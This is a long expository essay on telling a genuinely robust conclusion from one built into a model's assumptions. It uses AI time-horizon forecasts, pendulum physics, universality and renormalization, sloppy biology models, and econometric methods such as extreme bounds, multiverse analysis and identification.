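# When Conclusions Do Not Change with Their Inputs: A Test for Arguments about AI Risk

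## What does it mean for an answer not to depend on an input?

Forecasters and scientists use the word *model* for a set of rules that turns some numbers into others. The model takes in numbers called inputs, or parameters, and produces an output. For example, a mortgage calculator uses the loan amount, the interest rate and the number of years to calculate a monthly payment. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how much the output changes.

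Changing an input usually changes the answer. Occasionally the answer hardly changes, even though the input seems like it should matter a great deal. A physicist may see this as the first sign of a law, while a critic of a forecast may see it as a sign that the forecaster settled on the answer before looking at any data. Both interpretations come up in arguments about AI, where some forecasts of progress and some estimates of danger stay nearly the same whatever inputs are used.

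Many of these forecasts concern timelines, meaning when AI will reach some level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes several ways to forecast timelines, including expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project from trends in computing. These models often count effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses ten times the computation, and better algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

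Other forecasts concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it or more. The exact endpoints vary by model. A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence.

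Many timeline forecasts now use a measure from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AIs on the same tasks. They defined an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the AI succeeds half the time, though one can choose another rate, such as 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

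### A forecast from three numbers

Let H₀ be today's horizon, T its doubling time in months, and H* some threshold of interest. After t months the horizon is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Setting that equal to H* and solving for t gives the wait:

t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm just counts doublings. Growing eightfold takes three of them, so log₂(8) = 3.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) reported, citing The Information, that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If we round these figures to 40 hours and four months, and set the threshold at a working year of 2,000 hours, task length has to grow fiftyfold. That takes about 5.6 doublings, or a little under 23 months.

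Now suppose the forecaster got one of the numbers wrong. If T is eight months, the wait doubles to 45 months. If H₀ is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling, or four months. Even a tenfold error in H₀ adds or removes only about 3.3 doublings (log₂(10)), so the wait is 36 months starting from 4 hours and nine months starting from 400 hours.

H₀ can still matter for a different output, because sensitivity always concerns one input and one output. If the question is how long the horizon will be on a given date, rather than when it will reach a given length, a tenfold error in H₀ produces a tenfold error in the answer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of the horizon's length on a given date. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which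 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24. By March METR had estimated a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. The choice of doubling time, T, made a large difference to this forecast. Over eleven and a half months, five hours grows to about 17 if T is six and a half months, and to about 46 if T is 3.6 months.

The formula also assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. This is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of the model that no input setting changes. Past measurements give it some support because the exponential trend was not built into them. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's method estimates each AI's horizon without using its release date. A forecast needs the further assumption that the trend will continue.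 Growth might instead follow a logistic curve, which begins like an exponential and later levels off at a ceiling. METR does not fit such a curve because small differences in the early data can yield very different ceilings, so we may learn almost nothing about a ceiling even from excellent data on horizons so far. Statisticians would call this a problem of identification, which concerns whether the data could, in principle, distinguish between different values of a parameter.

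### Five reasons an output may not move

An output is insensitive to an input when changing the input changes the output little or not at all. With small alterations, the working-year forecast can be insensitive to an input in five ways.

The formula uses only the ratio of H* to H₀, so the unit of time cancels, and the forecaster may record both in minutes or both in hours. The choice of whose time counts as human time can also cancel. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. Suppose the factor is ten for every task. If both the 40 hours and the 2,000 hours are in contractors' time, they become 4 hours and 200 hours in maintainers' time, and the wait is still 23 months. But if the 40 hours are in contractors' time and the 2,000 hours are an experienced employee's working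 year, the factor of ten no longer cancels, and correcting for it adds 13 months to the wait.

The cancellation also fails if the factor differs between short and long tasks. This could happen if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler (2026) raises in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Such a difference would distort T as well.

An input can also stay in the formula but have only a weak effect, as H₀ does inside its logarithm. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) relied on this, noting that a tenfold measurement error would change the arrival date by only around two years at a doubling time of about seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to reliability. If an AI can do a task half the time now, its successors should do it 80% of the time two doublings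 later, or after 14 months at that pace.

This is less reassuring when the threshold is closer. If the threshold is a working month, the 167 hours that Kwa and colleagues used, instead of a working year, only about two doublings remain. A tenfold error in the estimated horizon is then larger than all the growth still needed. If the true horizon is 4 hours, the wait goes from about eight months to more than 21, and if it is 400 hours, AI has already passed the threshold.

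In other cases a different assumption largely determines the answer. Suppose the forecaster replaces steady doubling with superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is less than eight months however many doublings the horizon needs, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds 8. The wait is 8 × (1 − H₀/H*) months.

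| Starting horizon | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 4 hours | 35.9 months | 8.0 months |
| 40 hours | 22.6 months | 7.8 months |
| 400 hours | 9.3 months | 6.4 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that starts with a one-minute horizon reaches a horizon of one working year about five days later than an AI that starts at 40 hours. Measuring H₀ more carefully therefore makes almost no difference to the forecast. The date is a built-in conclusion, meaning that it comes from a structural assumption and not from the data or the inputs. (The timeline model behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, also gave similar dates from very different starting points, and the dispute about it centres on the shape of its growth curve.) The accelerating curve used here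 is a hyperbola, and METR found that a hyperbola fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential does. That poor fit is a reason to doubt the eight-month figure, but the small effect of H₀ is not a reason by itself.

An assumption can dominate for good reasons. If the horizon again doubles steadily every four months, but the AI in question can run only in a data centre that opens in 36 months, then the answer is 36 months for every starting horizon H₀ of 4 hours or more. The answer does not depend on H₀ over that range because of a construction schedule, which anyone can check.

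An input can also be disconnected, meaning that a forecaster presents it as part of the model but it never enters the calculation. For example, a spreadsheet might compute the date from H₀, H* and T, and also have a cell for the yearly growth of effective compute, backed by ten pages of careful discussion, that no formula refers to. If a reader sets that growth to zero, the working year is still 23 months away. The forecaster might reply that T already includes compute, since growth in compute helped to bring about the past doublings. This is a fair point about the past, but the reader is asking about a future without that growth, in which T ought to be longer, and the spreadsheet keeps it at four months. Distinguishing a disconnected input from a true cancellation requires reading the formulas, because changing the cell leaves the date the same in both cases.

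Finally, the forecaster may have varied the input over too narrow a range. Moving H₀ from 36 to 44 hours changes the wait by little more than a month, so a forecaster could report in good faith that the starting horizon does not matter. Real uncertainty about horizons is far wider. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model that upset her forecast, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months in the working example. Newer tests have not solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

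A range that is too narrow is harder to notice when it comes from proper statistics. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) later estimated about 131 days for models released since 2023. The earlier interval covered noise in the tasks and test runs but not a change in the trend, although Kwa and colleagues did say that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Anyone who tested a forecast only between 166 and 240 days would have missed the later estimate.

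### Three things people call robust

When an answer hardly moves, people tend to call it robust, and they use the same word for two other things.

ErnestScribbler calls METR's doubling time robust because it changed by less than 10% under every variation in how the analysis treated human completion times. The doubling time is therefore insensitive to that input, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

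Sarma and colleagues use "robust" to describe agreement between methods. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues call this shared direction robust while stressing that the dates depend heavily on definitions. In one survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Robustness analysis checks whether a result still holds when other assumptions replace a model's simplifying ones. A result can pass a test on its inputs and still fail this one badly. For example, the eight-month forecast barely changes with H₀, but it becomes a 23-month forecast if the model goes back to assuming steady doubling.

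A plan can also be robust, if it does well in many different futures. Sarma and colleagues suggest something close to this when they advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of waiting for agreement on a date. Such a plan does not need a robust forecast and, if anything, matters most when forecasts are fragile. For example, requiring AI companies to report serious accidents could be worthwhile whether working-year AI is eight or 45 months away, but that would not be evidence for either date.

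The data-centre forecast and the accelerating forecast each give almost the same date for a wide range of starting horizons, but the first rests on a building schedule and the second on a curve that somebody chose. So insensitivity to an input is neither a fault nor a merit by itself.

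## When do physicists count independence from a parameter as a discovery?

A pendulum takes nearly the same time to swing back and forth whether its weight is heavy or light, and small changes in the width of a small swing also make almost no difference. Physicists regard the independence from weight as one of the most precisely tested facts about nature, but the independence from width as an approximation that fails for wide swings. A student with a stopwatch would probably report both as the same kind of finding.

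### The mass of a pendulum and the width of its swing

Mass affects a pendulum in two ways. Gravity pulls on the weight in proportion to its gravitational mass, M, and the weight resists acceleration in proportion to its inertial mass, m. Suppose the string has length L and makes an angle θ with the vertical, and gravity has strength g. The part of the pull that acts along the arc is M × g × sin θ. Force equals inertial mass times acceleration, so

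m × L × θ″ = −M × g × sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. Dividing both sides by m × L gives

θ″ = −(M/m) × (g/L) × sin θ

Only the ratio M/m remains. If it is the same for every material, physicists can absorb it into the value of g, and the period of a small swing is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which does not depend on mass.

Newton's laws of motion would still hold if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass were different for lead and wood. Mass doesn't cancel for electric forces, since two objects with the same charge and different masses accelerate differently in the same field. So the cancellation is a fact about gravity that physicists had to check by experiment.

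The MICROSCOPE satellite, which flew from 2016 to 2018, carried two hollow cylinders, one of platinum alloy inside one of titanium alloy. Both fell freely around the Earth while instruments measured the electric force needed to keep them together. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, found that the cylinders' accelerations differed by −1.5 parts in 10¹⁵, with a statistical error of 2.3 and a systematic error of 1.5 in the same units, which is consistent with zero. A second pair of cylinders, both of platinum alloy, also showed no difference. This pair served as a check on the instrument, because any difference between identical materials would have had to come from it.

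For comparison, Loránd Eötvös and colleagues reported a precision of about 5 parts in 10⁹ in a 1922 paper. If M/m differed by 4 parts in 10¹⁵ between platinum and titanium, two pendulum clocks with weights made of those metals would drift apart by one second in about 16 million years. Physicists still want a better test, because some theories, including versions of string theory, allow new forces that would break the equality very slightly. Touboul and colleagues think an improved mission could reach one part in 10¹⁷.

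The period does depend on the width of the swing. A weight released from a wider angle has further to travel, but it also starts on a steeper part of the arc, where the pull along the arc is stronger. If the pull were proportional to the angle, these two effects would cancel and every swing would take the same time. But the pull is proportional to sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ, so wider swings take longer. The period exceeds the small-angle period T₀ by about 0.2% for a release at 10 degrees, 7% at 60 and 18% at 90.

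Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, calculate that the release angle has to stay below 7 degrees to keep the small-swing formula's error under 0.1%, roughly the precision a student can achieve with a stopwatch. They also used a laser beam to time a lead weight on a cotton thread, released from angles of up to 90 degrees, and their measurements closely followed the exact formula. A student with a stopwatch who tried only releases between 2 and 6 degrees would have seen no change in the period. But small errors add up in a clock, and according to *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012), a grandfather clock that swings 5 degrees to each side would lose between 4 and 8 minutes a week if its owner set the pendulum's length with the small-swing formula.

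### What units can and cannot rule out

Physicists can often use dimensional analysis to tell which quantities matter from their units, before solving any equation. Suppose a pendulum's period depends on mass, length and gravity in the form mᵃ × Lᵇ × gᶜ. The result must be in seconds. Only m is measured in kilograms, so a must be 0. Length is in metres and g is in metres per second squared, so the metres cancel if b + c = 0, and one power of seconds remains if −2c = 1. So the period is proportional to √(L/g).

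An angle has no units, so this argument can't rule out that the period depends on the width of the swing. Parwani, in *An Approximate Expression for the Large Angle Period of a Simple Pendulum*, writes the period as T₀ × f(α), where α is the release angle and the units place no restriction on f. Solving the equation of motion for fairly small swings gives f(α) ≈ 1 + α²/16, with α in radians. The units alone don't determine the 16 or the 2π in T₀.

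The general result is the Buckingham π theorem. If n quantities have units built from r independent dimensions, any relationship among them reduces to one among n − r pure numbers. The pendulum has five quantities (period, mass, length, gravity and release angle α) and three dimensions (mass, length and time). The two resulting pure numbers are α and the period multiplied by √(g/L).

The satellite is still needed, because the units argument eliminated the mass by assuming that there was only one mass to list. If we list inertial and gravitational mass separately, their ratio is a pure number, and units can't exclude it. The theorem, as *100 Years of dimensional analysis* (2007) sets it out, starts from a complete function of a given list of variables, so it can't show whether the list is right. The units argument therefore assumes independence from mass, which physicists know to be true from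 experiments.

The list also leaves out air. If we add the air's density, the weight's mass can matter again, because we can now form a new pure number. This is the mass of the weight divided by the mass of a cube of air with sides as long as the string. Lima and Arun chose lead partly to keep this effect small.

It is harder to know whether we can ignore a pure number once it becomes tiny. For the pendulum we can, because f(α) approaches 1 as α approaches 0. *Why dimensional analysis works* (Maruoka, 2026) describes a case where we can't, in which groundwater spreads through porous rock with fissures. Even after the water has spread much further than the width of the strip where it started, its height remains proportional to that width raised to the power 2c/(3 − 2c), where c depends on the porosity of the rock and its fissures. If c is ¼, doubling the starting width with the same total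 amount of water raises the level at the centre by 15%, however long the water has been spreading.

Physicists could not find this power from units alone and had to solve the equation. *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (2026) discusses a related diffusion problem in which the starting scale also still matters however long one waits. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) adds that whether such a power appears depends partly on which quantities the physicist chose to list.

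### Why fluids and magnets share a number

Water and its vapour have different densities when they share a closed vessel. The difference shrinks as the vessel gets hotter and disappears at a critical temperature of 647 K (374 °C). For carbon dioxide, the critical temperature is 304 K. Just below the critical temperature, the density difference is proportional to ε^β, where ε is the fractional distance from the critical temperature and β is a number called a critical exponent. A magnet's magnetisation follows the same kind of formula as it falls to zero at a critical temperature.

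Fluids such as water and carbon dioxide share the exponent β with certain magnets, even though these materials consist of very different particles with very different forces between them. Physicists call this universality. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reproduces a 1945 plot in which eight fluids fall on a single curve once we express each fluid's temperature and density relative to their values at its critical point.

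The values of β below come from data the physicist Leo Kadanoff published in 1971. The Ising model is a simplified magnet in which each atom on a grid points up or down and acts on its neighbours. Mean-field theory is an older approach that leaves out fluctuations. The last column shows what β means in practice.

| System | β | Fall in density difference or magnetisation when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
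| Carbon dioxide and xenon | 0.35 | 22% |
| Ising model in three dimensions | 0.315 | 20% |
| Ising model in two dimensions | 1/8 | 8% |
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | 29% |

The first two exponents differ by about a tenth, which Batterman treats as within experimental error. These old figures are imprecise by the standards of MICROSCOPE, but both are far from 1/8 and 1/2.

Physicists explain the agreement with the renormalization group, a procedure for finding out which details survive when we look at a system from further and further away. For a magnet it works like this:

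1. Average over small scales. Take 81 atoms on a square grid, divide them into nine blocks of nine, and replace each block with a single arrow that points whichever way most of its atoms point.
2. Rescale. Shrink the picture until the blocks sit as close together as the atoms did, and work out what forces between blocks would produce the same large-scale behaviour.
3. Repeat, and watch what happens to the parameters that describe the forces.

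The exact averaging rule hardly matters, which is a small robustness analysis in itself.

Random numbers illustrate the third step. Take a large set of independent draws from a lopsided distribution with a mean of zero. Add the numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps their spread the same. Each round divides the lopsidedness (skewness) by √2, so after ten rounds only 1/32 of it is left. Other peculiarities of the original distribution also shrink, and the result approaches the bell curve. But if the mean is slightly above zero, each round multiplies it by √2, and after ten rounds it is 32 times as large. Physicists call a parameter "irrelevant" if it shrinks and "relevant" if it grows. Distributions with tails so heavy that their spread is infinite don't approach the bell curve under this procedure.

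In a magnet, the distance from the critical temperature is relevant, so an experimenter has to set the temperature carefully to see the exponent. Details such as how strongly atoms act on their next-nearest neighbours are irrelevant. After many rounds, the descriptions of different magnets and fluids reach the same fixed point, a description that another round leaves unchanged, and the behaviour of the procedure near that point determines β. Batterman explains that the only features of the original system that still matter there are the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state, for example whether the atoms' arrows can point in any direction or only up and down.

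This theory predicts exceptions. A magnetic film that is effectively two-dimensional should have a different exponent from a solid block, and so should a magnet whose arrows can point in any direction. The theory applies only near the critical point, and universality covers β but not the critical temperature, which depends heavily on the forces between molecules and is more than twice as high for water as for carbon dioxide. A physicist who said that molecular details "don't matter" would have to specify which quantities they don't affect.

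### Models with many loose parameters

Biologists face a version of the same problem, because a model of a cell may contain dozens of reaction rates that nobody has measured. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 such models, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how much the predicted chemistry changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. All 17 models were very sensitive to a few combinations of parameters and hardly sensitive to many others, a pattern they call sloppiness. A change along the combination that mattered least generally had to be over 1,000 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as a change along the one that mattered most to have the same effect.

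The working-year forecast is a simple case. Its date depends on the ratio of the threshold to the starting horizon, so the date stays the same if both are multiplied by the same factor but changes if only one is.

An earlier model of how rat cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters. Its developers fitted them to 68 data points, and every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50. The model still made narrow predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked what would happen if biologists measured the parameters one at a time instead. One of the predictions involves 24 parameters. For about 18 of them, knowing that single parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if biologists measured the other 23 precisely and so knew every parameter better than after the original fit. The original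 fit gave a better prediction because it constrained the combinations of parameters that affect the prediction most.

Sloppiness does seem to be linked to universality. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) traces the success of simple large-scale theories in physics to the same ranking of important and unimportant parameter combinations. Quinn and Abbott (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, connect the tight and loose combinations to the relevant and irrelevant parameters of the renormalization group. But the cell models have no clean division between tight and loose combinations, because their sensitivities are spread roughly evenly from very large to very small. Sloppiness also depends on the data, and experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would remove it.

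Gutenkunst and colleagues tested predictions in detail for only one of the 17 models, the growth-factor model. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, which relies on their finding to justify working with uncertain reaction rates, overstates it by describing all 17 as giving valid predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues also varied the models' parameters but not their structure, so a sloppy model that leaves out an important reaction can still make a precise but wrong prediction.

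### Is "the details don't matter" an explanation?

The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, thought that even if a computer could calculate β for water from the quantum mechanics of every molecule, we would still not understand why β depends only on dimension and symmetry. Batterman agrees, and holds that showing why the details are irrelevant is itself an explanation. Batterman and Rice (2014) apply this to very simplified models in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a crude model can explain the behaviour of a real fluid because we can show why the differences between them don't affect that behaviour. Sharing some features with the fluid would not be enough.

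The philosopher Marc Lange disagrees. In a 2015 reply, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* summarises and criticises, Lange argued that belonging to the same universality class is itself a shared feature, so the new account reduces to the old one. He also saw no reason why an explanation must answer every further question it raises. In his view, a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody can say why the fluid has that symmetry. Batterman answers that the question is why symmetry and dimension are the features that matter, and that naming them doesn't answer it.

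Lange may well be right if we only want to explain one kettle of water. But someone who wants to apply a simplified model to a new substance needs to know that the omitted details don't matter there either, and a list of shared features can't establish that. Forecasters usually need to know this too, because they apply a simple curve to a future they haven't observed.

### The standard applied to a forecast

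Before physicists treat independence from a parameter as a discovery, they want a reason for the cancellation, a stated range where it holds, a prediction of where it fails, and a measurement that could have shown dependence on the parameter. Swapping platinum for titanium in an experiment could have changed the result, but changing the mass in a formula that contains no mass could not.

The accelerating forecast of about eight months partly meets this standard. Its shrinking doubling times help explain the insensitivity. The insensitivity is predicted to hold only when the starting horizon is small compared with the threshold, and it does fail outside that range.

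The forecast has no measurement in its favour. Its insensitivity to the starting horizon comes from the accelerating curve, and METR's data up to March 2025 favoured steady doubling. Defending the eight months would require newer data that favour the accelerating curve. Repeating the calculation from another hundred starting horizons would add no evidence for it.

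## How do economists tell a robust result from one that was built in?

Physicists could test whether mass matters by comparing platinum with titanium, but economists can seldom arrange such a comparison. They mostly work with records of what happened, such as which American states executed murderers in 1950, and have to decide which other differences between the states to allow for. Two economists can make different decisions about the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

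Economists usually rely on regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding other recorded variables, called controls, fixed. Much of the argument about robustness in economics concerns how the estimate changes when researchers choose different controls.

### The death penalty in 44 states

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, analyzed murder rates in 44 states in 1950. A regression with all his variables suggested that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of seven. The US Supreme Court had cited an earlier estimate of this effect, by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, when it allowed the death penalty to return in 1976.

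Leamer wanted to know whether the figure of 13 depended on the choice of control variables. He imagined five researchers who disagreed about the causes of murder. Each kept the variables he thought important in every regression, and could drop the doubtful ones or combine them in any proportions. Leamer then calculated the largest and smallest effects each researcher could obtain, a method known as extreme bounds analysis.

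| Leamer's name for the researcher | Variables always kept | Murders per additional execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 22.6 fewer to 0.9 fewer |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | 15.9 fewer to 10.2 fewer |
| Eye for an eye | Chance of execution | 28.7 fewer to 1.9 more |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | 25.6 fewer to 12.4 more |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | 17.3 fewer to 4.1 more |

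The right winger and the rational maximizer find deterrence however they treat the doubtful variables, but the other three can find that executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe. His ranges don't include sampling error, and the original estimate of 13 was already compatible with no effect by the usual standard of two standard errors.

He did not think economists could avoid such choices. He wanted them to publish the conclusions that follow from the full range of assumptions, so that readers with different opinions could see what their own assumptions imply.

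Critics soon attacked the method. An extreme value may require a control that nobody would defend, such as an odd blend of income and urbanisation. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, showed that the bounds can be calculated from a standard test of whether the doubtful variables belong in the regression. They also thought the method was as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis*, applied it to well-known economic models of demand, production and education to expose its flaws. Ehrlich was defending his own finding, but a test that rejects too many results is still a problem, and the problem was clearest in research on economic growth.

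### Thirty thousand regressions for each variable

By the early 1990s economists had linked dozens of variables to growth, from schooling to military coups. Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, applied a version of Leamer's test to these findings. They kept a few standard variables, such as a country's initial income, in every regression and added every possible combination of up to three others from a pool. A variable passed only if its estimate had the same sign and stayed more than two standard errors from zero in every combination. Almost every policy indicator failed. One of the few variables that passed was the share of national income that a country invests.

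Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, suspected the test was too strict for almost anything to pass. With enough regressions, one is likely to give the wrong sign by chance or because of a strange set of controls. Sala-i-Martin ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, and 58 of the variables failed. The exception was the Confucian share of the population, which is zero in most countries and mainly picks out the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

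Investment in equipment was statistically significant in 99.97% of its regressions and political assassinations in 0.02%, yet both failed the test. Initial income also failed, despite being significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions. So did the investment share, which had passed Levine and Renelt's version of the test.

Sala-i-Martin proposed looking at the whole distribution of estimates, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better. For 21 of the 59 variables, at least 95% of the distribution was on one side of zero. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller later used a related method in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth* (2004) and found 18 robust variables out of 67.

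This is a better summary than a pass or a fail, but it assumes that regressions that fit better deserve more weight. A regression can fit well because growth affects the supposed cause, for example if slow growth provokes coups. Sala-i-Martin pointed out this danger. Several of the 21 variables, including the one for war, fell below 95% when every regression counted equally.

### Running every defensible version

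Researchers in psychology and other fields later developed a similar idea under two names. Suppose a team studies whether small classes help pupils, and can defend four sets of controls, three ways of handling missing scores, two definitions of a small class and two tests. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses. In a multiverse analysis, the team runs all 48 and reports every result. A specification curve displays the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices that produced each one underneath it.

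A reader can then see whether the estimates cluster, and whether one choice splits them, for instance if small classes help on one test but not on the other. The team also can't publish only its favourite of the 48 analyses. Unlike extreme bounds, the curve shows how common a result is and leaves out versions that nobody would defend. But someone still has to decide which versions are defensible, and the 48 analyses aren't independent evidence because they all use the same pupils.

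A more serious problem arises when all the versions share an assumption. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, give the example of the 1966 Coleman report, a large American study of schools. It analyzed the data in many ways, including with and without controls for family background, and found only a weak link between school resources and achievement. Many later studies found the same. Researchers also often found that children in smaller classes did worse, even after controlling for demographic differences.

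Angrist and Pischke think this was at least partly because schools often put struggling children in smaller classes. Suppose small classes raise scores by two points, but the children placed in them would have scored five points below other children anyway. All 48 analyses could then show small classes lowering scores by about three points. Adding another 48 would not help unless some accounted for how schools assign children to classes.

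The same caution applies to METR's alternative analyses of its doubling time wherever they rely on the same tasks. It also applies to global sensitivity analysis, which varies many of a model's inputs at once but does not change the model's form.

Angrist and Pischke conclude that sensitivity analysis has helped economics less than better research design has. They mean designs that use a source of variation unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, such as a lottery or sometimes a historical event. In 1980, for example, Cuban emigrants arriving in the Mariel boatlift increased Miami's labour force by about 7% in three months. Economists could use this to study the effect of immigration on a city whose new arrivals had not been drawn there by a booming economy.

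Their best evidence is a 1986 study in which Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that had been evaluated in a randomised trial and re-estimated its effect with the standard regression methods. The estimates typically differed quite a bit from the trial's, and LaLonde doubted that a researcher could have found the right one by comparing the regressions statistically.

Angrist and Pischke are a little unfair to say that research design did not feature in Leamer's remedy. Leamer compared collecting more data of one kind to measuring the width of a coin by asking ever more volunteers with rulers, and said that at some point it is time to buy a micrometer. He urged economists to look for different kinds of evidence whose errors are unrelated, though he said less about where to find it. He noted that averaging two such studies halves the variance of the bias.

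### What the data cannot separate

Leamer also describes a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the droppings. Another farmer credits the shade. If every shaded plot has birds and no sunny plot does, comparing harvests can't show which explanation is right.

If a is the effect of the droppings and b is the effect of the shade, we can learn only a + b from the harvests. If the sum is 3 tonnes, a could be 3 and b could be 0, or the reverse, or a could be 5 and b could be −2. The sum is identified, but a, b and a − b are not.

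A statistician can still write down beliefs about all four quantities and update them as the harvests come in. Suppose the farmer's initial beliefs about a and b are separate bell curves, each centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement of a + b has a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how uncertain the farmer remains, in standard deviations.

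| Measurements | Uncertainty about a + b | Uncertainty about a | Uncertainty about a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Beliefs about a − b don't change at all. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as a drawback of analysing a model that the data can't identify. The calculation always works if the initial beliefs are proper probability distributions, but for some quantities the final beliefs are identical to the initial ones. Comparing the two therefore reveals some conclusions that came entirely from the analyst.

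It doesn't expose all of them. In the example, if the measurements average 3, the farmer's best guess for a moves from 0 to 1.5 and becomes more certain, which looks like learning. But the farmer split the 3 tonnes equally only because a and b seemed equally uncertain at the start. Another farmer, who began with a standard deviation of 2 for a and 1 for b, would credit 2.4 tonnes to the droppings. That farmer's belief about a − b would also move, from 0 to 1.8, although the harvests contain no information about a − b, so the two farmers would still disagree no matter how many harvests they measured.

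Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models describe a whole economy with many parameters. Economists often judge whether the data identify a parameter by checking whether beliefs about it have changed. In *On identification of Bayesian DSGE models*, Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2013) warn that beliefs can change even when the parameter is not identified.

One of their remedies is to check how fast the uncertainty shrinks as data is added. Chadha and Shibayama (2018), in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE models*, explain that an economist can feed the model larger and larger sets of artificial data. If a parameter is well identified, its estimate should keep getting more precise. In the table, a + b passes this test, but a fails because its uncertainty stops shrinking at 0.71.

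The doubling time in the working-year forecast involves a similar sum. If computation and algorithms improved together throughout the period, past horizons show their combined effect but not how much each contributed. A forecaster needs the separate contributions to predict what happens if growth in computation slows, and more measurements of the same trend won't provide them.

Researchers often assume that an inconvenient b is zero. Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model how this affects their beliefs over time. In their example, each experiment measures a true effect plus contamination and noise. Researchers run an experiment only when it seems plausible to ignore the contamination, and then update their beliefs as if there were none. If full contamination would add 2 to the result, and the experiments they run have a tenth of that on average,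 they become more and more certain of an answer that is 0.2 too high.

### When a stable estimate is uninformative

Economists often defend their estimate of b by adding controls. They argue that if the estimate barely changes, whatever they failed to measure probably doesn't matter much either. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows why this inference can be wrong.

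Suppose a researcher regresses wages on education when wages in fact depend only on ability. Ability has two parts, one of which explains much more of the variation in wages than the other. If the researcher controls only for the minor part, the estimated effect of education hardly changes because that part explains so little, and most of the bias remains.

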